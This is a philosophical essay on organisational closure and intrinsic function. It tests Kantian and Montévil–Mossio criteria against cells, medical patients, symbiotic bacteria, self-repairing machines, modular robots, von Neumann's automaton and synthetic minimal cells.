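Enzymes depend in this way on ribosomes and messenger RNA. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins by following the sequence that messenger RNA carries. Neither gets used up in the process, so both are constraints on it. The resulting enzyme then constrains some other reaction.

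This relation differs from a chain of processes, though the two are easily confused. If one constrained process turns A into B, and another turns B into D, the second process depends on the first because it needs B. But the constraint on the second process depends on the constraint on the first only if something in the first process helped to make it. In a watch, the turning of one wheel depends on the turning of the wheel before it, but the wheel itself, with its diameter and number of teeth, does not depend on its neighbour.

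Montévil and Mossio also distinguish direct from indirect dependence. Making an enzyme, for example, can take several steps, with different constraints on each. The enzyme's final shape depends directly on the constraints on the last step that affects it, and only indirectly on those on earlier steps.

### When a set of constraints is closed

A set of constraints has closure, in the strict sense, if it meets three conditions. Each constraint must depend directly on at least one other member, and at least one other member must depend on it, directly or indirectly. The set must also not divide into two separate closed sets, since otherwise two independent organisms would count as one system.

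An abstract diagram in the paper contains five constraints. Three depend on one another in a loop and form the closed set. The fourth depends on another constraint but does not help produce any, and the fifth helps produce a constraint but does not depend on any in the diagram. Both therefore belong to the environment, even though they interact with the system. A closed set can still be subject to a great deal of outside influence, and it always needs energy and materials from elsewhere.

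A closed loop has to mix fast and slow processes. If every constraint in it depended on a slower one, following the loop would lead to ever slower constraints and never back to the start. A cell takes longer to make an enzyme than the enzyme takes to catalyse a reaction, so here the dependent constraint is the faster one. In other cases it is the slower one. The enzyme alkaline phosphatase, for example, helps bone to mineralise, which takes much longer than making the enzyme. Because these processes run at different speeds, nobody can observe closure at a single moment. Biologists have to consider a period long enough for all the processes to occur, and then work out what depends on what. No effect precedes its cause, because the enzyme that helps to make a membrane today is not the one that the membrane will help to make tomorrow.

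Montévil and Mossio then identify biological functions with constraints that belong to a closed set. This definition largely replaces the 2009 conditions. A constraint's dependence on other constraints corresponds to C2, and its contribution to producing others corresponds to C1. Differentiation follows almost directly, since a closed set must contain at least two constraints, each with its own role.

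It also gives the better answer about the water cycle. Clouds turn into rain and rain turns into rivers, so each is the material for the next, and none constrains the production of another. The slope of the ground does constrain the river, but the water cycle did not make the hills. A river does dig its own bed, but Mossio and Bich think this makes no difference, because the cycle would exist even if rivers did not dig their beds.

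Theorists still disagree about whether a flame produces a constraint that acts on its own burning or whether external conditions are enough to explain everything it does. Mossio and Bich say that if it does produce such a constraint, a flame has an intrinsic purpose, although its parts still have no functions. In that case, a machine might conceivably also have an intrinsic purpose without having intrinsic functions.

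### A cell and a watch as graphs

The definitions are easier to apply if one draws an arrow from each constraint to whatever it helps to produce. Take a toy cell with just three kinds of part: a membrane, some enzymes and a template, which plays the role of DNA. Suppose that it makes each part in a single step, so that every dependence is direct. The arrows are:

- Template → enzymes. The template fixes the order of the building blocks in each new enzyme.
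- Enzymes → template. Some enzymes catalyse the reactions that repair and copy the template.
- Enzymes → membrane. Other enzymes catalyse the production of the membrane's molecules.
- Membrane → enzymes. The membrane keeps the building blocks concentrated enough for the cell to assemble new enzymes.

The toy cell has closure because every part has at least one arrow coming in and one going out, and the set does not divide into two closed sets, since the membrane by itself is not a closed set. The graph leaves out the cell's food because the cell consumes it. It also leaves out the warmth of the surrounding water, which affects every reaction but does not depend on the cell.

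The arrows for a watch look quite different:

- Watchmaker and cutting tool → wheels.
- Watchmaker and other tools → escapement.
- Watchmaker and other tools → replacement wheels, if any of the originals break.

The cutting tool is a constraint on the process that turns a brass disc into a wheel, since it shapes the disc and is still there afterwards. The wheel therefore depends on a constraint outside the watch. Inside the watch, the escapement constrains the motion of the wheels, and the wheels constrain how the spring's force reaches the hands, but neither helps to make another part.

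The watch's case may be an exception, because it keeps out dust and damp and so helps the wheels to last. Read strictly, the definition does not make the wheels dependent on the case, because the case does not constrain a process that produces their teeth or shape. Even if protection counts as maintenance, there is no loop, since the wheels do nothing comparable for the case. Finding a loop seems to require adding people to the graph and asking whether watches help to sustain their makers.

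*A Matter of Time* describes an experimental test for claims of closure, in which researchers disable a supposed constraint and see whether the rest of the system restores it, replaces it or compensates for its loss. The claim is weaker if the system did not need the constraint, cannot regenerate it, or got it from the experimenter or a host. If somebody takes a wheel out of a watch, the remaining parts do not make another. The paper recommends reporting a profile of such results, for several boundaries and timescales, instead of a yes or no. An isolated watch would show no recovery at any timescale, because its parts would only wear and corrode.

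A watch has no arrows of this kind, which is easy to overlook because brass is so durable. Montévil and Mossio remark that the components of a computer do not disintegrate when somebody takes the machine apart. The wheels of a watch can likewise lie in a box for a century without disintegrating. Proteins decay quickly, so a cell would not last long as a cell if it stopped renewing them.

The result depends on drawing a line between constraints and processes. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) questions that line, since every constraint changes over a long enough period and so is also a process. The paper proposes looking for cycles in which processes enable one another. Candles and the water cycle have closure in this broader sense, and closure of constraints is a special case of it. The ticking of a watch would probably have it too, since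 each swing of the balance enables the next. An organisational theorist who wants to exclude the watch therefore needs the narrower sense, and has to explain why producing a constraint matters more than sustaining a motion. The best reason is probably that only the narrower sense explains why the part is there, since the swing of the balance explains the next swing but not the existence of the balance.

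### What the theory keeps from Kant and what it drops

The account in the 2009 paper sounds much like Kant's, but Mossio and colleagues mention neither him nor the watch, and they hope for a single theory of artifacts and organisms. They cite theoretical biologists such as Robert Rosen, Maturana and Varela, and say their central idea is essentially the same as one in earlier work by Wayne Christensen and Mark Bickhard and by McLaughlin. They do not restrict functions to living things by definition, and in a note they leave open whether something non-living could meet the conditions, although every known case is alive.

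Related work, some of it older, appeals to Kant explicitly. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) quote his account of natural purposes and argue that biology can now go beyond it. Kant offered the account only as a guide for judgement, but Weber and Varela hold that organisms really have purposes. On their view, an organism's purpose is to keep itself in existence, whereas an artifact always serves a purpose outside itself. Varela had earlier denied that autopoietic systems have goals. Mossio and Bich also trace their view to Kant, as do Montévil and Mossio, and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* identifies Moreno and Mossio's book *Biological Autonomy* (2015) as another work that does so.

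These writers go beyond Kant for different reasons. Weber and Varela rely partly on the science of self-organisation and partly on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that people first know purpose from their own experience of being alive and wanting to go on living. They conclude that even the simplest organisms have a perspective of their own. Mossio and Bich try to explain purpose through causes alone. Their account is more useful for deciding whether watches and other machines have intrinsic functions, because we can check for closure without first deciding whether a thing has a point of view.

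Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, distinguish two ways biologists and philosophers have taken up Kant. The heuristic approach uses talk of purposes as a guide to finding mechanisms, and many of its supporters add that natural selection explains the appearance of design. The naturalistic approach, which organisational theorists take, treats purposiveness as a real feature of organisms. Gambarotto and Nahas favour the naturalistic approach but think both depart from Kant in important ways.

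The organisational theorists keep Kant's second condition, that the parts of a natural purpose produce one another, and treat it as a causal fact about organisms. They drop his first condition, that the parts depend on an idea of the whole, at least in the form Kant gave it. On their account, the whole is the closed set of constraints, which exists because its parts maintain one another, and nobody has to have thought of it beforehand. This removes the tension that Kreines found between the two conditions, because a concept no longer has to guide matter from within.

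The distinction between constraints and processes also gives a fairly plain meaning to Kant's "formative power". An enzyme that helps build a membrane shapes material without being used up, and other parts of the cell give the enzyme its own shape. Rosen had expressed a similar idea using Aristotle's distinction between the material a thing comes from and the efficient cause that acts on that material. He defined an organism as a system that produces all its own efficient causes. A watch's wheels and levers are efficient causes too, but the watch doesn't produce any of them.

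The organisational theorists drop the idea of the whole, but in Kant's scheme that idea brought in purpose and supplied a standard for the parts. They have only continued existence to put in its place. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that design has not entirely disappeared from their theory, and that they still have work to do on how organisms regulate their form and on the role of purposes in evolution. One of the paper's examples is a rare butterfly that is half male and half female. An observer might call it malformed, or might revise the idea of what such butterflies can be like. If it flies, feeds and stays alive, it meets the standard of continued existence as well as any other butterfly does. To say that something has gone wrong with it, one needs a further standard, such as what is normal for its class or what natural selection favoured in its ancestors.

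## Organisms that depend on outside help, and whether outside repair disqualifies

If a thing's own standard is its continued existence, it seems to matter who keeps it in existence. A mechanical watch needs somebody to clean and oil it every few years, whereas a cut on a hand closes by itself. But a heart is still for pumping blood after a surgeon has mended one of its valves, so the need for outside repair doesn't seem enough to show that a watch has no functions of its own.

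### Too much upkeep or too little

Nicholson makes the strongest case that upkeep matters. On his account, people have to decide on a machine's repairs and carry them out, while an organism does both itself. He links this to the fact that a machine keeps the same material until somebody interferes with it, whereas an organism constantly breaks down and replaces its material, so only its organisation lasts. A machine is therefore repaired only occasionally, but an organism could not exist without repair.

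"Outside repair" has to mean repair from outside the whole organism. Nicholson himself points out that an organ, considered alone, resembles a machine, because it relies on the rest of the organism to make and repair it. If repair from outside the organ removed its functions, hearts and livers would have none. C2 even requires such repair, since the system has to maintain the part.

Mossio and colleagues suggest almost the opposite way of telling artifacts apart. In a note, they propose that a self-maintaining organisation both produces and maintains a biological part, but only produces an artifact. This criterion sets artifacts apart because they depend on people too little, whereas Nicholson thinks they depend on people too much.

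A stone axe fits the note. Somebody chipped it into shape hundreds of thousands of years ago. Its user probably had to resharpen it to keep it useful, but it has survived in the ground ever since without any upkeep.

A watch fits both descriptions in part, since it needs servicing to keep good time but would survive for decades unused.

A server in a data centre fits Nicholson's description best, because technicians keep replacing its failed drives and fans. But it is a problem for the note, because people are self-maintaining systems that both make and maintain the server, which seems to put it in the same category as a heart. One could reply that a server also survives in a storeroom, so only its operation depends on the technicians. This reply seems right, but it shows that the note is about what keeps an artifact in existence, while Nicholson is mostly concerned with what keeps it working.

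The axe is the most useful of these cases because, on the organisational account, its edge has no intrinsic function even though nobody maintains it. The edge lacks one because the axe doesn't make or renew it. Outside repair might still take intrinsic functions away from something that otherwise had them, and to find out whether it does, we have to look at organisms.

### What an organism can depend on

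In an interview in *Organisms or Machines?*, Jain (2016) asked Nicholson how organisms differ from machines, given that they need food, suitable surroundings and, in the human case, doctors. Nicholson answered that organisms act on their own behalf but are not self-sufficient, and that they die when matter and energy stop flowing through them. This answer works well for food but doesn't deal with doctors, because a surgeon who fits an artificial heart valve supplies something other than fuel.

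It helps to separate three things that a system may need from outside:

- **Materials and energy.** An animal needs food and oxygen, and a watch needs winding.
- **Surrounding conditions.** An animal needs a tolerable temperature, and a watch needs to stay dry.
- **Constraints.** A system may need others to make or renew the structures that channel its processes, as when a surgeon supplies a valve or a watchmaker supplies a wheel.

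Every organism depends on outside materials, energy and conditions. Mossio and colleagues allow for this sort of dependence when they remark that self-maintenance is not independence. Bich makes the same point in *Biological Organization*, noting that closed systems determine only some of their own conditions of existence.

Bich (2019), in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*, describes a hypothetical set of catalysts, from before there were cells, that help to make one another but cannot make a membrane. In open water they would drift apart, but in a tiny pore in a rock they might stay concentrated enough to keep making one another. The pore would do a membrane's job, although the catalysts did not help make it. Bich holds that the set would still have closure, but would depend on its surroundings more directly than a cell does.

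Dependence on others for constraints is more serious, because closure consists in constraints helping to produce one another. Bich makes a similar distinction between two ways organisms can help each other. If they only exchange nutrients, each still controls its own chemistry. But bacteria living in a film on a surface sometimes exchange enzymes when food is short, and then one bacterium's enzymes control reactions inside another. Bich also describes a small crustacean that enters a fish, cuts off the blood supply to the fish's tongue until the tongue falls off, and then attaches itself to the stump as a replacement. Bich argues that organisms that rely on one another's constraints can still keep their own closure.

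The same distinction makes the server look less dependent. Its electricity and cooled air correspond to an animal's food and warmth, so only the replacement of its components could count against its having intrinsic function.

### Patients

A patch of tissue in the wall of the heart normally sets the heart's rhythm by sending electrical signals. If the signals come too slowly or don't get through, a surgeon can implant a pacemaker, a battery-powered device with wires that carry small electrical pulses to the heart muscle. Many pacemakers monitor the heart and send a pulse only when a beat is late. The battery typically lasts five to fifteen years, after which a surgeon replaces the unit.

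A pacemaker times the heartbeat, but the heart muscle still contracts using energy from its own cells, and the body still feeds and renews those cells. The heart therefore meets both C1 and C2, so its function is intrinsic. The pacemaker meets C1 because it helps keep the patient alive, but it fails C2 because the body neither makes nor renews it. By the 2009 definition, the pacemaker is useful to the body in the way oxygen is, and any function it has is extrinsic, coming from the people who made it and use it.

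Dialysis is a harder case. Healthy kidneys remove wastes such as urea from the blood and regulate its salt and water. Someone whose kidneys have failed completely will usually die within weeks without treatment. In the most common form of dialysis, a machine pumps the patient's blood past a thin membrane for about four hours, typically three times a week, and wastes pass through the membrane into a fluid on the other side. The membrane is a constraint on this exchange that other people made, and the patient can't live for long without it.

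But most of the patient's body still maintains itself. The liver makes proteins for the blood, the bone marrow makes blood cells, and the heart pumps blood to all three. These organs help produce and maintain one another, so they still have intrinsic functions. Dialysis doesn't replace everything kidneys do. Kidneys also produce a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells, and many patients need injections of a manufactured version.

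Mossio and colleagues call each way in which a member of a class can keep itself going a "regime of self-maintenance", and they allow an individual to change regime when a part fails. A dialysis patient, for example, changes to a regime that includes a clinic. Sometimes the organism makes the change without help. Nicholson describes how Kurt Goldstein found that the brain-injured soldiers he treated withdrew to a narrower range of activities, which they could still manage.

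The 2009 definition does not rule out such a regime, and one of the paper's own examples seems to involve one. Mossio and colleagues suggest that the noise of the heart might have a secondary function, because it helps doctors diagnose disease and so keep the heart going. One may well doubt that a heart is ever *for* making a noise. But if they are right, medical care can add a function to an organ without removing its original one.

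Medical repair also relies heavily on the body's own repair. After a surgeon lines up the ends of a broken bone, the bone grows together, whereas a broken watch wheel stays broken after a watchmaker lines up its halves. Kant's grafted bud is like the bone, since a gardener puts it in place but the plants do the joining. Nicholson could defend his view by saying that outsiders do all of a machine's repairs and only some of an organism's. That is a better claim, but it rests on what the parts do for one another rather than on what outsiders do.

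### Infants, silkworms and maize

A newborn baby can't find food and loses heat quickly, so it depends on other people for materials and conditions, in this case food and warmth. Its mother also provides more than materials and conditions. Her antibodies cross the placenta before birth and protect the baby for its first few months. Human milk also contains an enzyme that digests fat, which helps because a newborn's pancreas makes little of its own. The enzyme is a constraint on the baby's digestion, and the mother's body made it.

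A baby would die without care, but its own organs build its new bone and muscle from milk, and it depends on others for very few of its constraints. An axe needs no help yet makes no part of itself, so how much help something needs is a poor guide to how much of itself it makes.

People in China domesticated the silkworm about five thousand years ago. The adult moths have wings but can't fly, and the caterpillars rely on keepers to bring them mulberry leaves. Without keepers the species would probably die out. Yet a caterpillar grows to roughly ten thousand times its hatching weight in about a month, and it makes all the new tissue itself, including the glands that produce its silk.

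Nicholson holds that human use gives domesticated organisms an additional function. In the interview with Jain, he extends this to bacteria engineered to produce useful chemicals. He says the bacteria still make all the other chemicals they need for their own metabolism, and would work only on their own behalf if left to themselves. Most silkworms would starve if left to themselves, so that last point doesn't apply to them. But the point about metabolism is the relevant one here, and it does apply, because a silkworm's gut digests leaves for the silkworm even though a keeper brought the leaves and wants the silk.

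Maize depends on people at a different stage. Farmers in what is now southern Mexico bred it from a wild grass, teosinte, around nine thousand years ago. Ripe teosinte ears break apart and scatter their seeds, but maize kernels stay on the cob, inside the husk. If an ear falls to the ground, its seedlings come up in a dense clump and mostly crowd one another out. So maize needs people to separate the kernels and sow them.

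Once sown, each maize plant grows its own roots and leaves, which have intrinsic functions as clearly as those of teosinte do. The pollen and kernels are harder to classify, because Mossio and colleagues assign reproductive functions to a system of successive generations, and in maize that system needs a farmer in every generation. Sowing is probably best treated as a surrounding condition, because the farmer moves the kernel, much as the wind moves the pollen, but doesn't make the embryo inside it. If so, the reproductive parts of maize still have functions for maize, even though it can't reproduce for long without people.

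### A bacterium that has lost essential genes

The hardest cases are organisms that have lost the ability to make some of their most basic constraints. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, describes one in a mealybug, a small insect that feeds on sap. The bacterium *Tremblaya* lives inside the insect, and another, *Moranella*, lives inside *Tremblaya*. Together they make amino acids that the insect needs. To make phenylalanine, for example, *Tremblaya* does the early steps and passes the product to *Moranella*, which works on it and passes it back. *Tremblaya* then works on it again, and the insect completes the last step.

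*Tremblaya* and its partners exchange materials, but *Tremblaya* also needs their help to make proteins. It has only about 120 genes for proteins, whereas the common gut bacterium *E. coli* has more than four thousand. It lacks the genes for the enzymes that attach amino acids to the small carrier molecules that bring them to the ribosomes. No cell can build proteins without these enzymes, so the partners must supply either the enzymes or the loaded carriers. Every protein *Tremblaya* makes therefore depends on constraints it did not produce.

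*Tremblaya* may still partly maintain itself. It has genes for parts of its ribosomes, and its ribosomes help to make proteins for new ribosomes. This mutual production couldn't happen without the partners, but Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure allows outside constraints to act on a closed set, so the partners' contribution doesn't by itself destroy closure. Determining whether the remaining set is closed would take a detailed study of what *Tremblaya* still makes.

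Holt argues that symbionts like these serve ends outside themselves and also keep ends of their own. Serving the larger system does not cancel a symbiont's own ends, Holt says, because only an individual can serve something beyond itself. This seems right about how the two kinds of end relate. Holt's evidence that the symbionts are still individuals is weaker, because it is only that they have some control over their own organisation, which a part of a cell might also have.

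Mitochondria, which release energy from food in animal and plant cells, may show where this process leads. They descend from free-living bacteria. In humans, their own DNA codes for just 13 of their proteins, and the cell makes the other thousand or more from genes in its nucleus. Bich suggests that the ancestors of mitochondria lost the ability to achieve closure, and that the host cell incorporated them into its own closure.

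If that is correct, a system can rely on others for constraints so heavily that it loses its closure. A mitochondrion is no longer a separate system, but its enzymes still have intrinsic functions as parts of the cell, unlike the wheels of a watch, because they help supply the cell with energy and the cell makes and renews them.

### A threshold or a matter of degree

In all these cases, a system that receives outside help keeps its intrinsic function as long as enough of its parts still produce one another. "Enough" could mean a definite threshold, or it could mean only that systems qualify to different degrees.

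The best argument for a threshold comes from the definition of closure. Montévil and Mossio say that whether a system has closure is usually a yes-or-no question, because it depends on whether the dependencies form a circle. They form one in the toy cell, where enzymes help make the template and the membrane, which in turn help make the enzymes.

Suppose an experimenter supplies finished membranes, and the cell stops making its own. The membrane is now merely useful, like the pore in the rock. But the template and the enzymes still help produce each other, so they form a closed set and keep their functions. Now suppose the experimenter also supplies fresh templates, and the enzymes stop repairing and copying them. The template and the membrane still help make enzymes, but the enzymes no longer help make either, so no closed set remains and none of the parts has an intrinsic function.

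As the number of parts from outside rose from none to one to two, closure survived the first change and vanished with the second, rather than fading gradually. This also explains how outside supply can take away an intrinsic function. It does so by replacing production inside the system, not merely by helping it.

The best argument for treating this as a matter of degree is that real dependencies are rarely all-or-nothing. A baby gets some of its fat-digesting enzymes from milk and makes some itself, and the proportions change as it grows. A pacemaker may trigger nearly every heartbeat or only a few. If a cell made one per cent of its templates and an experimenter supplied the rest, there would still seem to be a circle under the definition, but only barely, and it would be odd if that one per cent decided whether the cell qualified.

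A second reason to think in terms of degree is that the circle of mutual dependence can include more or less of a system. Suppose manufactured devices replaced everything in a body except two kinds of protein that helped to make each other. On a strict reading, those proteins would still have intrinsic functions, but the body as a whole would be more like a well-serviced machine than a healthy animal. Bich notes that Montévil and Mossio speak of a "tendency to closure" when they describe how strongly different systems depend on one another, so their framework has some room for degrees.

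The two views can be combined. Once it is clear which constraints help to produce which, a given part either belongs to a closed set or doesn't, but how many of a system's parts belong, and how much of their production happens inside the set, are matters of degree. A system needs only one closed set to have intrinsic functions, and two constraints that help to produce each other would be enough to form one. This applies to a machine as much as to a cell, however many of the machine's other parts came from a factory.

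## Machines that repair themselves and organisms that were designed

Imagine a watch whose case contains a small mechanical arm with its own battery. When a wheel wears down, the arm cuts a new one from a strip of brass and swaps it for the old one. This watch replaces missing parts and repairs itself, two things that Kant said a watch doesn't do.

However, none of its parts meets both C1 and C2. The wheels meet C2 because the watch makes and replaces them, but they fail C1 because they only turn the hands, which does nothing to maintain the watch. The arm meets C1 because it keeps the watch in repair, but it fails C2 because somebody has to bring a new cutter from outside when the old one goes blunt. A graph of the watch therefore has an arrow from the arm to the wheels but none from the wheels to the arm.

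The result changes if the mainspring, instead of a battery, drives the arm through two of the wheels. Each of these wheels then helps the arm cut a spare for the other. The two wheels form a closed set on Montévil and Mossio's definition, even though the arm still comes from a factory, because the definition allows a closed set to depend on constraints outside it. The wheels would therefore have the intrinsic function of driving the arm, but not of turning the hands.

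A watch can repair itself and still have no intrinsic functions, because its parts have intrinsic functions only if they also contribute to the repairs. The same issue arises for real machines.

### Self-healing plastic and self-printing printers

In 2001, engineers at the University of Illinois described a plastic that mends its own cracks. They mixed tiny capsules of liquid and grains of a catalyst into an epoxy resin. A crack breaks the capsules in its path, and the liquid runs into the gap, hardens when it meets the catalyst and glues the two sides together. The mended plastic regained up to 75 per cent of its original toughness.

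The capsules arguably meet C1, since they help keep the plastic in one piece. They fail C2 because the plastic can't make capsules, and each one works only once. In skin, by contrast, the cells that close a cut also produce new skin that can itself heal. The plastic also fails C3, since the engineers put its distinct structures there.

The RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, can print roughly half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. It prints plastic pieces such as brackets and gears, while suppliers provide the motors, electronics and heated nozzle, and a person assembles the machine.

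Suppose an owner replaces each worn bracket and gear in a printer with one that the printer has made. The bracket holds the print head steady while the printer makes a new gear, and the gear feeds in the plastic for a new bracket. Strictly speaking, the two parts form a closed set, like the two wheels that drive the arm. It is more consistent to accept that they have a small intrinsic function, even though the process depends on the owner to order the parts and fit them. Maize also doesn't reproduce for long unless somebody sows it, and that didn't seem to deprive its parts of their functions. This implies little about the rest of the printer, because it doesn't make replacements for its motors or nozzle.

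*How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* proposes a self-replicating machine on the Moon, built around a 3D printer, that would use local materials and energy. The paper compares 3D printing to what ribosomes do. Ribosomes make proteins that go into new ribosomes, so the comparison holds only if the lunar printer can print the parts that do the printing.

### Robots that grow by taking in parts

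*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes robots that grow by picking up parts. It sets two criteria for calling such a process metabolism. The robot must grow by its own abilities, with physical help only from robots made of the same components, and nothing may come in from outside except energy and robots or robot parts. The criteria don't require a robot to make any of its parts.

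The robots all consist of one kind of module, the Truss Link, a bar 28 centimetres long that can extend to 43. Each link contains two motors, a small computer and batteries, and has a magnet at each end that can grip other links from a wide range of angles. The link lets go by pulling the magnet back inside its shell.

A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, six links started on a sloping, carpeted track. Three formed a triangle and three formed a star, and the two then combined into a flat shape with a tail. This shape crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a ten-degree slope. Its steps became shorter, but it took one every 16 seconds instead of every 36.

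The robots could also recover from some kinds of damage. After falling off a 30-centimetre ledge and breaking apart, they sometimes regained their shape, though several attempts failed. In another experiment, a tetrahedron replaced its walking stick. Links contract and let go when their batteries run low. The tetrahedron latched onto a fresh link, and the old one dropped off and rolled away. The tetrahedron then toppled over twice to get into position and picked up the replacement.

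A person controlled all the physical robots from a keyboard, sometimes by starting pre-programmed movements. The team adjusted the track over 37 attempts to form a tetrahedron, and the first one formed on the sixth try after the last adjustment. The team also simulated 2,000 runs in which the links received random commands. The flat six-link shape formed in 44.3 per cent of these runs, but a tetrahedron never formed.

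The links in the tetrahedron's frame meet C1, because a robot whose frame has collapsed can't pick anything up. Whether they meet C3 is less clear than it was for the watch. The links are all alike when they arrive, and each one's position in the robot determines whether it becomes a walking stick or part of the frame.

C2 is the main difficulty, since no robot makes a link. In the robot's favour, a link lying on the carpet supports nothing until the robot puts it in place. Wyder and colleagues compare their modules to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms build proteins, and organisms do also take in ready-made building blocks. But an amino acid can't do what an enzyme does, whereas a link can already crawl, grip and let go before it joins a robot. *Self-Concern Across Scales* similarly distinguishes between machines that build copies of themselves from supplied materials and systems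 that continually synthesise their own parts, and places existing self-replicating robots in the first group.

The operator's control of the robot by keyboard is at least as serious a problem. The two criteria rule out physical help but allow commands. Somebody has to decide which link goes where, and in these experiments the operator did. The operator's commands therefore shaped the robot's assembly, but the robot did nothing to produce the operator.

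### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could contain its own instructions for assembly. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains the design. The machine is surrounded by a plentiful supply of simple parts and has three units:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of a machine and builds that machine from the parts.
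- The copier, B, copies a description without interpreting it.
- The control unit, C, makes A and B act in the right order.

Let φ(X) stand for the description of a machine X. If somebody gives the machine φ(X), the control unit has B copy the description and has A build X by following it. It then attaches one copy to the new machine, which gives X + φ(X). Since X can be any machine, it can be A + B + C. So a machine consisting of

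(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

builds another machine consisting of exactly the same things.

Von Neumann's design uses the machine's description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it as if it were any other object. The description therefore only has to cover A, B and C. It doesn't have to include a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. Cells use DNA in both ways, though von Neumann had the idea before anyone knew DNA's structure.

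If the machine's description also covers a further device D, each new machine will include D, and a chance change to the part about D will pass to later generations. Von Neumann later worked out a version on a grid, in which the machine and its description took up about 200,000 squares. Nobody ran it on a computer until 1995, and then only with some simplifications.

Von Neumann also saw that the result depends on which parts the machine starts with. If the parts are too large and can already do too much, he said in 1949, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". The Truss Link is open to this objection. Von Neumann's own elementary parts included rigid bars, switches and devices that contract like muscles. None of them can build anything alone, so the machine's ability to build comes from how they are arranged, and the machine reproduces that arrangement.

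In this design, the constructor makes new constructors, copiers and control units, and the copier makes the descriptions that constructors follow. Templates and enzymes in a cell produce each other in much the same way. The machine also makes several structures with different jobs, as C3 requires.

But it makes all of them for another machine. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design has no system for maintaining itself and leaves out fuel and energy. If a constructor breaks, it stays broken. An individual automaton fails C1 because nothing its constructor does helps keep that automaton going. It also fails C2, because its parent made its parts.

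A line of such automata comes closer to meeting the three conditions than a single automaton does. Nicholson holds that reproduction maintains a self-producing organisation, of which parent and offspring are different instances. If so, the constructor helps to maintain the organisation that produced it, and the line meets all three conditions. Mossio and colleagues suggested something similar for reproductive organs but had not worked it out in 2009.

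The plastic repairs itself, but only with materials it doesn't make. The automaton comes much closer to having intrinsic functions because it makes all its own parts, although it can't repair itself. Repair would be easy to add, at least on paper. The constructor can build anything from a description, including spare parts, so the automaton would need only a way to detect faults and fit the spares. It would then meet C1, C2 and C3 on its own. P2 is therefore a generalisation about the artifacts people have built so far, and the three conditions allow a machine to be an exception.

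### A bacterium with a designed genome

A self-repairing automaton of this kind would still have started as somebody's design. If that is enough to rule out intrinsic functions, the automaton would lack them even if it met the three conditions. Synthetic biology provides a partial test of whether being designed does rule them out.

In 2010, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute chemically synthesized the whole genome of a bacterium and used it to replace the genome in a cell of a related species. In 2016 they reported a cell with a much smaller synthetic genome of 473 genes, fewer than in any natural organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. Their first attempt to design a minimal genome from existing knowledge had not produced a living cell, so they disrupted genes to find out which ones the cell could do without. They still did not know what 149 of the 473 genes did.

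Nicholson denies that the 2010 experiment created an artificial organism, since the researchers put a copy of a natural genome into a cell that already existed. *A Matter of Time* reports that nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. The minimal cell is open to Nicholson's objection too, because its first membrane and ribosomes came from an ordinary bacterium.

However, these borrowed parts soon become negligible. The minimal cell divides about every three hours, and each division splits the original proteins between two daughter cells. After 20 divisions, or two and a half days, the average cell contains less than a millionth of them. The chemically made DNA becomes just as rare, because the two strands of a DNA molecule separate when the cell copies it. At most two of the million or so descendants contain a complete original strand. Earlier cells made nearly everything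 in the others. Although people planned the genome, the parts of these cells produce one another and meet all three conditions.

The 149 genes of unknown function also count against the idea that a designed thing gets its functions from its designers. The researchers kept these genes because the cell needed them to live or to grow well, and had no more specific job in mind for them. Yet biologists can still investigate what each gene is for, as they would in a natural bacterium. One could fairly object that the genes came from a natural bacterium and kept the functions they had there. A cell with genes that nobody had copied from nature would be a better test.

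Nicholson thinks that even a cell built from scratch would act on its own behalf. He sets artificial origin aside because it needn't go together with extrinsic purposiveness, but this won't persuade anyone who thinks they must go together. A better reason comes from imagining two identical bacteria, one natural and one designed. In both, the ribosomes persist because they make proteins that help the cell make ribosomes. If that explains why the natural cell's ribosomes have a function, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also explain why the designed cell's do. Defenders of the selected-effects account would disagree, because they think the function depends on the cell's ancestors.

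Kant's position on a designed bacterium is harder to determine. The bacterium meets his second condition, because its parts produce one another. But he also says that a thing is a product of art if an idea of the whole caused its parts, and here the researchers had that idea. Kant did not need to resolve this conflict, because he thought human art was infinitely far from making such a thing.

Design can give an organism further functions. *An evolutionary approach to Function* (2013) describes a bacterium engineered so that its colonies change colour when a toxin is present, and suggests that detecting the toxin is both a biological and an artifactual function. The cell makes the proteins that detect the toxin, so they meet C2. The example leaves open whether the colour change helps the bacterium. If it doesn't, the proteins fail C1 and have only the extrinsic function that the engineers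 gave them. If the proteins also helped the cell survive the toxin, they would have an intrinsic function too by C1 to C3.

### Working for somebody else's benefit

Another reason machines might lack intrinsic function is that they work for somebody else's benefit. McLaughlin's contrast between the elephant's heart and the air conditioner's pump suggests this, since only the heart works for the good of the thing it belongs to.

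On McLaughlin's analysis, a part has a function in a system if it does something good for the system and thereby helps to produce or renew itself. In *Having a Good*, McLaughlin (2009) says that anyone who calls pumping blood the heart's function assumes that the animal has a good. An air conditioner has no good of its own, so on this analysis its pump has no function in the sense that a heart does. In *Artifacts and Organisms*, McLaughlin (2009) concludes that artifacts have purposes, and that talk of their functions may be mere metaphor. He allows that the parts of complex artifacts are slightly harder to describe this way.

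Nicholson accepts that machines have functions, but he too looks at who benefits. The series of beneficiaries in an organism stops at the organism itself, so he says that whole machines, unlike whole organisms, have functions.

A dairy cow shows the limits of this claim, because the whole cow serves a purpose, which is to supply the farmer with milk. Nicholson's exception for domestic animals covers her, but it means that knowing whether something is an organism isn't enough to tell whether the whole thing has a function. One also has to know whether anybody uses it.

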